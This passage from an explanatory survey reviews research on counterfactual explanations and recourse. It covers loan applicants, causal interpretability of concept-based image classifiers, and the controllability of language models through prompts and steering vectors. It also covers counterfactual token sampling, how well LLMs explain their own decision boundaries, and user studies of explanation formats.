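| Advice, compliant case | 50 | Approve all 100 | 50 |
| Improvement-focused advice at 95% | 95 | Approve all 100 | 5 |

The theorem weights both kinds of mistake equally. It also assumes that people at the boundary have exactly a 50% chance of a good outcome, that the advice recommends the nearest approved point, and that people who act on the advice follow it precisely. Fokkema and colleagues extend the result to models that are only nearly optimal. In their experiments on simulated and real data, advice increased the error in a large majority of cases. They conclude that recourse in its current form is not reliably beneficial and needs rethinking.

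Lower accuracy doesn't always leave the lender worse off. In the compliant case, 50 people repay and 50 default. If the lender earns as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default, it breaks even, just as it did by refusing everyone. Thirty more people are able to repay than before, but 50 now default on loans they would not otherwise have had. In the defiant case, the lender loses money, with 80 defaults and 20 repaid loans.

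The last row suggests that sending people well past the boundary could avoid the problem. Fokkema and colleagues agree that considering the probability of a good outcome is crucial to escaping their result. They argue that existing methods for robust or realistic advice don't account for this probability, so any that avoid raising the error do so by luck. Improvement-focused recourse controls it, but this requires causal knowledge, and applicants have to make more effort.

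Lenders may also change their models because they expect to give advice. Suppose every applicant can learn to make her income look 0.3 higher than it is. The lender can raise its cut-off from 1 to 1.3 and approve the same people as before. But someone with a true score of 1.1, who already qualified under the old cut-off, now has to inflate her income. Fokkema and colleagues prove a general version of this for the defiant case, where advice creates work for everyone and benefits nobody. In the compliant case, a lender that plans ahead can reduce its errors by giving advice.

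### Whether the lender should keep its promise

An applicant who spends months following a lender's advice wants the approval she was led to expect. The lender wants to be free to update its model, and doesn't want to approve people who have only made themselves look creditworthy. If it guarantees approval for following advice that doesn't improve the outcome, it commits itself to decisions it knows are wrong, as a 2022 paper by König and colleagues points out. Without a guarantee, though, the applicant may put in the effort and still be refused. König and colleagues argue that advice should either stay valid indefinitely or have a clear expiry date.

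Improvement brings the two sides' interests closer, because any accurate model should give a more favourable prediction to a person who has become more likely to repay. But the applicant may reasonably prefer an easier route. Miller and colleagues note that people usually judge what counts as gaming from the system operator's point of view, and cite an argument that gaming can be a legitimate way for individuals to exercise control. König and colleagues add that gaming may be justified when a model's task is morally questionable.

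Ganesh and colleagues argue that the lender should share responsibility for keeping its advice valid. Methods for robust advice usually assume that the lender could switch to any plausible new model, so the applicant has to prepare for all of them. But retraining often produces several models that are about equally accurate, and the lender can choose one that approves an applicant who followed its earlier advice. Suppose 70% of these models would approve the applicant's new profile. If the lender trains three independently, the chance that at least one approves her is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. The benefit is smaller when many people return at once, because the lender has to pick a single model for all of them, and the one that approves her may refuse someone else who followed the lender's advice.

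## What-if questions about concepts in an image

The lender's model takes income as an input, so anyone with access to the model can enter a different income. Suppose instead that an image classifier predicts whether people will find a face attractive, and a man asks what it would have predicted from his photograph if he had smiled. The classifier takes pixels as input, and none of the 12,288 numbers in a colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels records by itself whether he is smiling.

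Anyone with the classifier can edit these numbers and see how the prediction changes. The pattern that changed a prediction from panda to gibbon was an edit of this kind. A smile is a concept, meaning a feature of the scene that people recognise. It affects many pixels at once, as well as other concepts, because smiling lifts the cheeks and often opens the mouth. If someone pastes a smiling mouth onto the photograph and leaves the cheeks as they were, the classifier's output is correct for the edited picture, but it may differ from the prediction the man would have got by smiling.

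Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, study when recorded data can answer what-if questions about concepts in an image. They use a structural causal model in which hidden factors produce the concepts, and the concepts and further hidden factors produce the image. The classifier predicts from the image or from the concepts. To ask a what-if question about a smile, we intervene on smiling in the model and follow the effects through to the prediction.

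### Two classifiers that agree on every photograph

Hwang and colleagues call a class of models causally interpretable for a question if any two models in the class that agree on all the observed data also agree on the answer. In symbols, for any models M₁ and M₂ in the class,

if P₁(V, X, Ŷ) = P₂(V, X, Ŷ), then Q₁ = Q₂

where V is the concepts, X is the image, Ŷ is the prediction and Q is the answer to the what-if question. A "model" here includes the equations that produce the face as well as the classifier.

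One of their examples has a hidden factor that makes people smile and also leaves its own trace in the image. We can think of it as a good mood that shows in the eyes. Everyone in a good mood smiles, and nobody else does. One classifier predicts "attractive" (1) if the person is smiling, and the other does so if the person's eyes show a good mood. For a photograph of a smiling man, they give these predictions:

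| Classifier relies on | Photograph as taken | Had he not smiled |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 1 | 0 |
| Mood | 1 | 1 |

The last column differs because the intervention removes the smile but leaves his mood unchanged. In the data, smiles and good moods always occur together, so the two classifiers agree on every photograph. More photographs of the same kind wouldn't help to tell the classifiers apart.

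Hwang and colleagues prove that models that use the raw image are never causally interpretable for such questions, whichever concepts the question changes and however the concepts affect each other. Every concept affects the image, and so do hidden factors such as mood. To find the prediction for the man without his smile, we would need to know every detail of that other photograph that the classifier might use. Photographs of people as they were don't determine those details. Giving the classifier a list of concepts as well as the image doesn't help, because it can still use the same details.

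### Why labelled concepts are not enough

A concept-based model first estimates a set of concepts from the image, such as smiling, high cheekbones and gender, and then makes its prediction from those estimates alone. The mood in someone's eyes isn't one of these concepts, so it can affect the prediction only by changing the estimates of the others. Some datasets include concept labels for training the first step. For those that don't, developers commonly get labels from a model trained on both images and text.

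The concepts can still affect each other, though. Suppose a concept-based model predicts "attractive" for anyone who is smiling or has high cheekbones, and the photograph shows a smiling man with high cheekbones. Without the smile, his prediction depends on whether his cheekbones would still have looked high. In the data, 60% of smiling people have high cheekbones, compared with 30% of everyone else. Hwang and colleagues give two sets of equations that fit these figures:

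- In the first, how a person's cheekbones look when smiling is unrelated to how they look otherwise. The photograph is no evidence about his unsmiling face, so the chance of "attractive" is 0.3.
- In the second, 60% of people have a face shape that high cheekbones require. They all have high cheekbones when they smile, and half of them do when they don't, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of unsmiling people. The photograph shows that the man has this face shape, so his chance is 0.5.

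The data fit any answer from 0 to 0.5. The 30% of people who have high cheekbones when not smiling could all be among the 60% who have them when smiling, or all among the other 40%. The same problem arose with the budgeting course, where an experiment couldn't show its effect on one applicant.

A user could instead switch the smiling input off and leave the cheekbones input on. This model would then certainly predict "attractive". But that prediction is for a man who stops smiling while something keeps his cheekbones high, much like an applicant who gets a raise but holds her spending fixed.

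### Which concepts the model may use

Hwang and colleagues prove that a concept-based model is causally interpretable for a question exactly when

T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W)

T is the set of concepts the classifier uses, and W is the set the question changes. ND(W) contains the concepts that nothing in W affects, directly or indirectly. So the classifier may use only the concepts the question changes and those they do not affect. The question gives the new values of the first group, and the second group keeps its values from the photograph, so every value the classifier uses is known.

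Smiling affects cheekbones but not gender. A model that uses smiling and gender therefore passes the test for a question about smiling, and adding cheekbones makes it fail. The result for other questions can be different:

| Classifier uses | Change smiling | Change smiling and cheekbones | Change gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image | No | No | No |
| Smiling, cheekbones and gender | No | Yes | Yes |
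| Smiling and gender | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle column is for the question in which both inputs are set by hand. For the classifier with all three concepts, the paper's list of answerable questions has smiling and gender where it should have smiling and cheekbones. This appears to be a misprint, since the entries above follow from the theorem.

When a model passes, we can calculate the answer in two steps. For the man without his smile, it is

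Σ P(Ŷ | not smiling, gender) × P(gender | image)

summed over the possible genders. Suppose the classifier predicts "attractive" for anyone who is smiling or female, and the first stage of the model is 90% sure that the photograph shows a man. The chance of "attractive" without the smile is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that any error in estimating the concepts carries over into the answer.

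The developer needs to know only what smiling affects, not the whole causal graph. The model can also use age and hair colour, because smiling affects neither. If users will ask several questions, the model may use any concept that the test allows for every question, so there is always a single largest set to choose.

The same test explains why a lender that didn't know the exact equations could guarantee the result of spending less but not the result of a raise.

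### What the restriction costs

A model that uses more concepts can be more accurate, but it may be causally interpretable for fewer questions. Hwang and colleagues describe this trade-off as fundamental, although a model can sometimes handle an extra question without using fewer concepts. For example, a model limited to smiling and gender so that it can handle questions about smiling can also handle questions about gender.

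The researchers measured the trade-off on 60,000 artificial images of coloured handwritten digits, some with a bar at the top. Digits from 5 to 9 usually have the bar and lower digits usually don't. The label to predict depends on the digit, the colour and the bar, with 10% of labels flipped at random. Because the researchers wrote the equations that generated the data, they knew the true answer to every what-if question.

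Of the four trained models, the one that used all three features (digit, colour and bar) was the most accurate, and the one that used only the digit was the least accurate. But estimates of what the most accurate model would have predicted for a different digit were far from the truth, because changing the digit can also add or remove the bar, and the data aren't enough to tell for which images it would. For the model that used only digit and colour, estimates for a different digit were correct. Estimates for a different colour were correct for all four models, since colour affects neither of the other features.

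Under this example's equations, the best possible accuracy is 90% with all three features and about 85% without the bar, so making the digit question answerable lowers it by about five percentage points. The loss would be larger in a problem where most of the useful information came from concepts that the question affects.

The second experiment used CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, including attractiveness. Hwang and colleagues assumed that smiling affects cheekbones and whether the mouth is open. Their model, which used only smiling and gender, consistently gave higher predictions when they asked what would have happened if the person had smiled. For models that also used cheekbones, or cheekbones and an open mouth, the estimates often did not increase.

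Hwang and colleagues point out that the first result agrees with common sense. This is fairly weak evidence, because the question is what a classifier would predict, and its predictions may not match people's views about smiling. Nobody knows the equations that produce real faces, so there was no known true answer to compare with.

Another approach keeps all the concepts and models the links between them. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici et al., 2025) builds a causal graph into the classifier and reports that the classifier performs as well on new data as models without one. People can also correct a wrongly estimated concept partway through a prediction, which improves the predictions that depend on it. Hwang and colleagues object that methods of this kind often do not guarantee that two models of the same type, trained on the same data, will give the same what-if answers.

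### Learning which concepts affect a black box

An auditor usually has to examine a classifier built by somebody else, and can't choose its inputs. Sani and colleagues therefore ask more generally whether a concept affects the classifier's output at all. Their method needs a set of images with labelled concepts and the classifier's prediction for each image.

A concept can go with a prediction without affecting it. The auditor's list of concepts may also leave out something important, such as the lighting, which then acts as a hidden common cause. Sani and colleagues handle this with an existing algorithm called FCI, which works roughly as follows:

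1. Link every concept to every other concept and to the prediction.
2. Remove the link between two variables if they are statistically independent, either overall or among images that match on some of the other variables.
3. Work out the possible directions of the remaining links from the pattern of independences, given that a prediction can't change what is in the image.

Each concept that is still linked to the prediction then has one of these marks:

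| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Concept → prediction | The concept affects the prediction |
| Concept ↔ prediction | A hidden factor affects both, and the concept does not affect the prediction |
| Concept ◦→ prediction | The concept affects the prediction, a hidden factor affects both, or both are true |

The method assumes that separate effects never cancel out exactly, since a cancellation would look like independence.

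Sani and colleagues first tried it on artificial images of bars, circles and triangles. They built a classifier whose output depended only on vertical and horizontal bars. Triangles were more common in images with horizontal bars, so they were also associated with the prediction. The researchers then left horizontal bars off the list of concepts, as a real auditor might. FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the prediction and linked triangles to it only through a hidden factor. An auditor would learn that removing triangles won't change the prediction and that the list is missing a concept that affects it.

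They also examined a neural network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays with about 75% accuracy. The data were 239 X-rays, labeled for seven findings using radiologists' reports. Over 100 random resamples of the data, the most consistent possible causes of the prediction were infiltration (abnormally dense areas in the lung), atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and effusion (fluid around the lung). Masses and nodules were not among them. LIME and SHAP highlighted large parts of the lungs in the same images. Several abnormalities can occupy the same place, so this doesn't show which one mattered.

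The three findings are medically plausible, but the choice of X-rays limits what we can conclude. The images without pneumonia all came from patients whose reports listed no findings, so any of the seven findings was a sign of pneumonia in this dataset. The common findings would also have been easier to link to the prediction than the rare ones.

An arrow from effusion to the prediction, even if correct, means only that effusion affects the network's predictions in general. A particular patient couldn't learn from it what the network would have predicted for them without the fluid.

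### Editing the image and running the classifier

The impossibility result for raw images concerns answers worked out from observational data. A user can still edit a photograph and run the classifier on the new version. Removing the man's smile while leaving his eyes alone is enough to distinguish the two classifiers in the first example, because the prediction changes only for the classifier that relies on smiles.

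Sani and colleagues describe how Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a gun. After a crude edit made the skin light beige, the service labelled the thermometer as a "monocular". In another case, researchers compared photographs of the same skin lesions with and without violet highlighting, and found that the highlighting substantially changed how likely a commercial network was to classify a lesion as cancer.

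Edits like these are informative because skin colour and highlighting can change while the rest of the picture stays the same. A smile is harder to isolate, because whoever makes the edit has to decide what happens to the cheeks, mouth and eyes. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) treats concepts as causes of the image and warns that they are far from independent. Cars and bicycles, for example, often appear together. It proposes training an image generator that takes concepts as inputs, so that a user can change one concept and run the classifier on the new image.

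*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) applies this idea to a classifier that predicts whether a face is young. To find out what the classifier would predict if a young person were old, the method generates several older versions of the face, with different combinations of glasses and grey hair. In one example, the classifier still labelled the version without glasses or grey hair as young, and the others as old.

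The method then averages over the versions, weighting each by its probability. If an older version of this person had a 30% chance of having neither glasses nor grey hair, the chance of the label "old" would be 70%. The classifier's output for each generated picture is exact, but the 30% has to come from a causal model of how people age.

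## Controlling a language model by changing the prompt

The lender's model takes two numbers and outputs yes or no. A language model takes whatever text the user types and outputs more text, so nobody can list all its possible inputs or draw its decision boundary. The user may also want something that is a matter of degree, such as a more formal letter or a shorter summary. Users who don't get this at first can reword the request or tell the model what was wrong with its reply.

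A user's control over a model depends on which outputs they can get, whether they can get them regardless of how the conversation began, and how closely the output follows the request. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) observe that methods for steering generative models usually assume this control without testing for it. They propose a test that works on any model the tester can query.

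### A conversation as a control process

Cheng and colleagues describe a conversation in the terms engineers use for control systems. The starting state is the text that opens the conversation. At each turn the user enters an input, the model replies, and a program measures the reply. To measure formality, for example, they use a neural network that scores text from 0 (informal) to 1 (formal).

The reachable set of a starting state contains every measured value that some series of user inputs can produce in a given number of turns. For loan applicants, this set contained feature values, but here it contains outputs. A model is controllable over a range of values if users can reach the whole range from every starting state. Cheng and colleagues also define a looser version that requires this for only a chosen share of starting states (90% in their experiments).

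Suppose a conversation can start in four ways: with nothing, "Hi", "Hello" or "Hey". The user then asks for a sentence with a length from 1 to 10. If users can get each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 from three of the four starting states, the model is controllable over those lengths for 75% of starting states, even if the three states differ between lengths.

Nobody can try every prompt, so the method draws requests at random and records what comes back. To decide how many to draw, Cheng and colleagues divide the formality scale into ten bins of width 0.1 and ignore any bin that random requests hit less than 5% of the time. For any other bin, the chance that m conversations all miss it is at most 0.95ᵐ. The chance that they miss at least one of the ten bins is therefore at most 10 × 0.95ᵐ. Getting this below 5% takes

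m ≥ log(0.05/10) / log(0.95) ≈ 103.3

so 104 conversations are enough. In general, with N bins, a minimum hit rate of p and an allowed failure rate of δ, the requirement is

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

The formula uses no information about the model. Cheng and colleagues checked it on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, by running the procedure 200 times and comparing the results with 10,000 scored replies. About 40 conversations would have been enough in that case, but the formula gave roughly 2.5 times that number.

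To cover many starting states, they repeat this from randomly chosen ones and keep only the values reached from every one. If users can reach a value from only 90% of starting states, the chance of reaching it from all of 57 randomly chosen states is about 0.25%.

A value that the test finds unreachable may still be reachable with a different kind of prompt. Cheng and colleagues confirmed by hand that some prompts produce scores at both ends of the formality scale. A user could probably get a very informal sentence by typing it and asking the model to repeat it. So a negative result means the kind of request tested rarely or never produces the value. This result is weaker than the proofs of fixed predictions for loan applicants, which cover every action on a finite list.

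### How closely the output follows the request

Cheng and colleagues tested how well prompts control formality in three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In each conversation, they asked the model for a story with a randomly chosen level of formality. If the story missed that level, they gave the model the requested and actual scores and asked it to try again.

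Without examples in the request, none of the models covered the whole range of formality within five turns, and all three leaned towards formal text. When the researchers added five example sentences, with formality levels from 0% to 100%, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Qwen3-4B followed the requests most closely, with a median error of 0.09.

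Larger models did better but remained imprecise. Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, coverage kept growing with size, but the error fell little beyond 4 billion. Without examples, the 14-billion-parameter model was still off by about 0.25 on average. Formality picked at random, regardless of the request, would be off by about 0.33, the average difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1.

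Some sample conversations suggest how Qwen3-4B did so well when given examples. It usually took the example closest to the requested level and changed a few words. When the request was for 25.65%, it wrote a variation on the 25% example, "Wow I'm so tired", and after one correction it reached 25.24%. But when the request was for 96.31%, its first four replies all scored above 99%, and its fifth repeated its second, "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once."

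That sentence isn't a story either, but the test measures only formality. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) uses a stricter standard. A reply must express the requested quality, stay fluent, and follow the rest of the instruction.

How well a model could be controlled on one property was a poor guide to how well it could be controlled on another. Qwen3-4B always produced odd or even numbers when asked, but it covered only 7% of the range when asked for a sentence with a given average word length. Gemma3-4B covered 61% of that range but did not have full control over odd and even numbers. The word-length test may have been slightly unfair to all the models, because one of its five examples lists the average word length of "Stop redistribution!" as 10 letters when it is actually 9.

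Image generators had trouble with simple requests too. Cheng and colleagues asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, using 80 kinds of object, and counted the results with an object detector. The best generator, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects, while random counts would be off by about 7. Its counts rose with the requested number, with a correlation above 0.9, but a user who asked for exactly 12 apples would often get a different number. The generators also tended to put objects in the centre when the request named a corner.

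A model that can produce the full range of outputs may still give users little control over which one they get. Two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, passed the test of controllability for colour saturation because they produced images across the whole range. But the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. A user could eventually get any level by making enough requests, but asking for a particular level hardly helped.

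### Prompts and internal activations

Anyone who can run a model's code can also steer it by adding a fixed list of numbers (a steering vector) to its activations, the values that its layers compute. This often works no better than prompting. In average scores for nine models from *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), prompting beat a standard steering method by 99.2 to 98.2 for formal style and by 93.0 to 64.1 for replies in Arabic, but lost by 41.5 to 48.1 for informal style. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that in three small models, success rose at first and then fell as the steering got stronger. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when a vector reliably makes replies more polite, the experiment establishes only a control handle, meaning that adding the vector changes the output. It doesn't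 establish that the vector is where the model represents politeness, because the vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and the effect may come from a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. Better evidence would be that the vector has the same effect on very different texts and doesn't change unrelated behaviour.

### Separating the prompt's effect from chance

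If a user rewords a prompt and gets a different answer, the new wording may not be the reason, because the same prompt can produce different answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

One solution is to remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, as Cheng and colleagues did in their main experiments. When they sampled instead, the broad pattern was the same, but the outputs followed the requests less closely. Another solution is to run both prompts many times and compare how often each answer appears. This shows the average effect of the new wording, but not whether it would have changed the particular answer the user received. Pearl classes that as a question about imagining, and answering it requires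 a structural causal model.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, build such a model into the sampler. For each possible token t, the sampler draws a random number Uₜ from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It then picks the token with the largest value of

log(probability of t) + Uₜ

With this distribution, each token's chance of being chosen equals the probability the model gives it. The random numbers Uₜ are the latent variables. To find out what the model would have written after an edit, we recompute the probabilities for the edited text and reuse the same random numbers. In the loan examples, we had to infer the latent variables from the applicant's record, but here the computer can save them.

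Suppose the only possible tokens are A, with probability 0.6, and B, with probability 0.4, and the sampler picks A. Editing the prompt then raises A's probability to 0.7. If the sampler draws new random numbers, it will still pick B 30% of the time, and the user might wrongly blame the edit. If it reuses the old ones, it will always pick A again, because the edit only made A more likely. If the edit instead lowers A's probability to 0.5, a sampler that reuses the old random numbers will pick A again in 0.5/0.6, or about 83%, of the cases in which it first picked A. In the other 17%, the edit causes the change to B.

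Resetting the random seed is not enough if the user edits a word partway through a reply. The random numbers would restart from the beginning, so the first new token would get the numbers originally used for the first token of the reply. Chatzi and colleagues avoid this by storing the random number generator's state at every step, which takes very little memory.

They tried this on a short story by Llama 3 8B about a Captain Lyra, who searches for a golden island. When they changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and let the model continue with new random numbers, the story diverged within a few words. When they reused the original random numbers, the next sentence was identical, and the captain still found the island. But Lyra's treasure vanished and she was left alone, while Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. Because the random numbers were the same, the name change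 caused this difference.

In a larger test, the researchers changed one random token in each of 4,000 replies from two models. On average, the continuations stayed closer to the original text when the sampler reused its random numbers.

The method can also reveal biases that don't appear in group averages. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B invent census records for 114 people. The median income was identical for men and women. The researchers then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the same random numbers. Most of the men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most of the women's stayed the same or rose. The effect was moderate, and it also appeared when they held fixed everything listed between sex and income, such as occupation.

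These answers depend on the choice of sampler. Other samplers would give each token the same probability as this one does but respond differently to an edit, much like the two models of the budgeting course. A developer can settle this by choosing the sampler, whereas a lender can't choose the equation behind someone's spending. For text that already exists, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) assumes a Gumbel sampler and infers which random numbers could have produced the text.

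*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this approach always makes the original token more likely than it would be in a new draw. In the two-token example, A had a 50% probability after the edit but an 83% chance of being kept. This can be a problem if the edit changes what the token means. For example, if the edit reorders the options in a multiple-choice question, the method will still favour the letter A, even though A now stands for a different answer.

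### Asking the model what would change its answer

A user could also ask the model what to change. If a language model rates a patient as at high risk of heart disease, a doctor might ask what would have to be different for a low-risk rating, and the model might answer that a blood pressure of 110 would have been enough. Such an answer is called a self-generated counterfactual explanation. Anyone can check it by entering the changed case in a new conversation.

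In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this with seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. They used three prediction tasks with two to four features each, such as predicting whether someone of a given age and education earns over $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so they could run each model on all of them and find the smallest change that flipped each answer.

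When the prompt asked only for a change that would flip the answer, the changes nearly always worked but were much too large. On the income task, an average of 97% of the changes flipped the prediction. o3 succeeded every time on all three tasks, but it overshot the boundary by 16%, 42% and 50% of the greatest possible distance between two inputs. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it gave the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time.

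When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would work, most of the changes were too small, and the success rate on the income task fell to 36%. The changes that worked were close to the boundary, but no model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task. It is as if the loan applicant, who needs an income of 1.5, were told first that 10 would have been enough, and then that 1.2 would.

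Mayne and colleagues looked for other explanations of the failures. Rewording the request in 20 ways made little difference, and neither did using other measures of distance. An unstable boundary wasn't the cause either, because when they reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the changes that had originally failed also failed under every rewording. The remaining explanation is that the models are bad at predicting their own answers.

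Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models on a wider range of tasks, including a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions such as whether to grant someone a loan. For five of the models, 84% to 90% of the proposed changes produced the intended decision, but for the other two only about a third did.

School mathematics problems were much harder, because the revised problem had to produce one particular number. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B correctly gave 16 pounds as the weight of a box of sweets. When asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed an initial weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, and in a new conversation the model gave 26. Across the seven models, 0% to 13% of the revised problems produced the intended number. Some of these failures are probably arithmetic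 mistakes, since the prompts asked for an answer without working.

The success rate for mathematics rose to between 17% and 86% when the earlier conversation stayed in the models' context. That conversation included the intended number, so the models may have repeated it. A user who checks an explanation in the same chat can therefore get a misleading confirmation.

### Larger and newer models

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, compared ten models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another, and then edited each text as little as possible to flip their own answer. Each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the success rate (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 14.7).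 That is an average over all sizes, and the gains were small at the top. These are the results for the Qwen models with the basic prompt:

| Parameters (billions) | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17% | 53% |
| 3 | 22% | 55% |
| 7 | 65% | 80% |
| 14 | 81% | 84% |
| 32 | 92% | 95% |
| 72 | 94% | 94% |

Mayne and colleagues, however, found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. One reason may be that their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and most of the gains in this table have already occurred by that size. The tasks also differ. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes only one word of a film review but moves it well past the boundary, so a model can succeed without identifying where the boundary is. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text stayed the same, and say their edits are not necessarily the smallest possible.

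When the models were first asked to list the words behind their answer, they usually made smaller edits that better matched the words human readers had marked as important. But this didn't reliably make the edits work. For the largest Qwen model, success on film reviews fell from 94% to 83%, while for Llama 8B it rose from 80% to 94%. An explanation that looks more sensible to a person can therefore be a worse guide to the model's behavior.

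Training may help more than prompting. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models trained on the measured effects of edits to their own prompts became substantially better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) examines whether a model trained this way learns about itself or only about the earlier version that supplied the training examples. It reports that the model's explanations follow its changing behaviour, even though the examples stay the same. Both papers test whether a model can predict the effect of a given edit, which is easier than finding the smallest edit that works.

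Nobody appears to have published comparable measurements for the frontier models of 2026. The largest language model in the GenCtrl experiments has 14 billion parameters, Chatzi and colleagues used models with 8 billion, and the newest models Mayne and colleagues tested date from early 2025. Today's best models may well follow a request for 25% formality much more closely than Qwen3-4B did, but it is unclear how much of the range users can reach with them, or how often the models' smallest edits work.

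Newer models can also run as agents, which take actions such as running programs. An agent with access to a fresh copy of its own model could test a proposed edit on that copy, and revise the edit until the answer flipped, before reporting it. Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactual explanations in much the same way, and the agent's search would not require knowing the model's decision boundary in advance.

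## What people learn from these explanations

An accurate explanation helps an applicant only if she can understand and act on it, and researchers have rarely tested whether people can do either. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, count more than 350 algorithms for generating counterfactual explanations. They describe their own experiments as the first to test whether these explanations are the best format for people trying to reverse a decision.

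### Choosing what to change

Participants in these experiments played career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship. They read a rejection letter that explained the decision, then chose courses for the student to take before reapplying. The plan had to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. Its length depended on the course timetable, which the algorithm behind the explanation did not use.

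The first experiment compared counterfactual explanations with reason codes, which list the features that most influenced the decision. Students were accepted about equally often with either. But when the timetable made the recommended courses slow to complete, participants with counterfactual explanations chose plans that got students accepted later. Most of them said they had focused on getting the student accepted, while participants with reason codes more often also considered speed.

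The loan applicant could make the same mistake. If the lender tells her that an income of 1.5 would have been enough, she may look for extra shifts even though she has children to care for. If the lender instead lists income and expenditure as the reasons, she may notice that spending less would be easier.

In the second experiment, adding how much each feature counted didn't significantly improve on reason codes. In the third, two counterfactual explanations led to more acceptances than reason codes did, but the plans were still slower when the timetable conflicted with the advice. Participants liked reason codes least in all three experiments, so people may not prefer the explanation that helps them most.

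Upadhyay and colleagues designed the awkward timetable on purpose, so their results show that counterfactual explanations can lead to worse plans but don't show how often this happens. Reason codes help only if they list features worth changing, and SHAP and LIME often failed to do this in tests by Cheon and colleagues.

### Interactive what-if tools

A person could try different inputs and see how the prediction changes, instead of reading a suggestion. In *Outcome-Explorer*, Hoque and Mueller (2021) interviewed ten people familiar with online services such as credit card approval. Eight described repeatedly changing their inputs to get a better decision.

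Hoque and Mueller built a tool that displays a causal graph. When the user changes one variable, the tool updates the variables it affects and the predicted outcome. They tested a simplified version on 18 people with no expertise in machine learning. Each person used both the graph and an interface with input boxes and SHAP charts. Both interfaces used the same causal model to make predictions. One task was to lower the predicted price of a house from $35,000 to $25,000 with the fewest and smallest changes possible.

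Some changes had no effect because the user had already fixed the variables through which they would have worked. For example, once someone sets an applicant's income to 1.5 by hand, adding a training course that raises income makes no difference. People made an average of 5.68 changes to variables that had no effect with SHAP and 3.00 with the graph, a 47% reduction with a medium effect size (Cohen's d of 0.68). Some people using SHAP changed these variables even though the charts showed zero importance for them, because they thought the variables might matter indirectly or later.

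The total number of changes fell from 12.74 to 10.21. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of 18 people could easily miss a real difference of that size. People took about the same time with both interfaces. They rated their understanding at 6.11 out of 7 with the graph and 4.34 with SHAP, but they trusted the two equally.

The graph shows which variables have no link to the outcome, so people may have made fewer wasted changes only because they could read it. The graph was also correct about the model, because it was the model. A lender's graph of how income affects expenditure could be wrong, and the experiment didn't test whether people would notice.

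*Preference Elicitation* (Esfahani et al., 2024) describes a similar tool, GAM Coach, which generates counterfactual explanations and lets people change the feature values to develop their own plan.

### Predicting a language model's answers

Language models often fail to identify a change that would alter their answer, but their ordinary explanations might still help people predict how the models will behave. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* with 28 volunteers and OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4.

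The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. For example, the first question might ask whether all birds fly, and the follow-up whether some birds fly. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

The explanations raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. There were 100 questions of each type, and chance alone could produce an overall difference that small. The results varied by type of follow-up:

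| How the follow-up differed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote a variation | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote a variation | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote a variation | 58% | 58% |
| It reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| It added relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| It replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
| It changed a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |

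When the follow-up reversed an assumption, people did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, even with an explanation.

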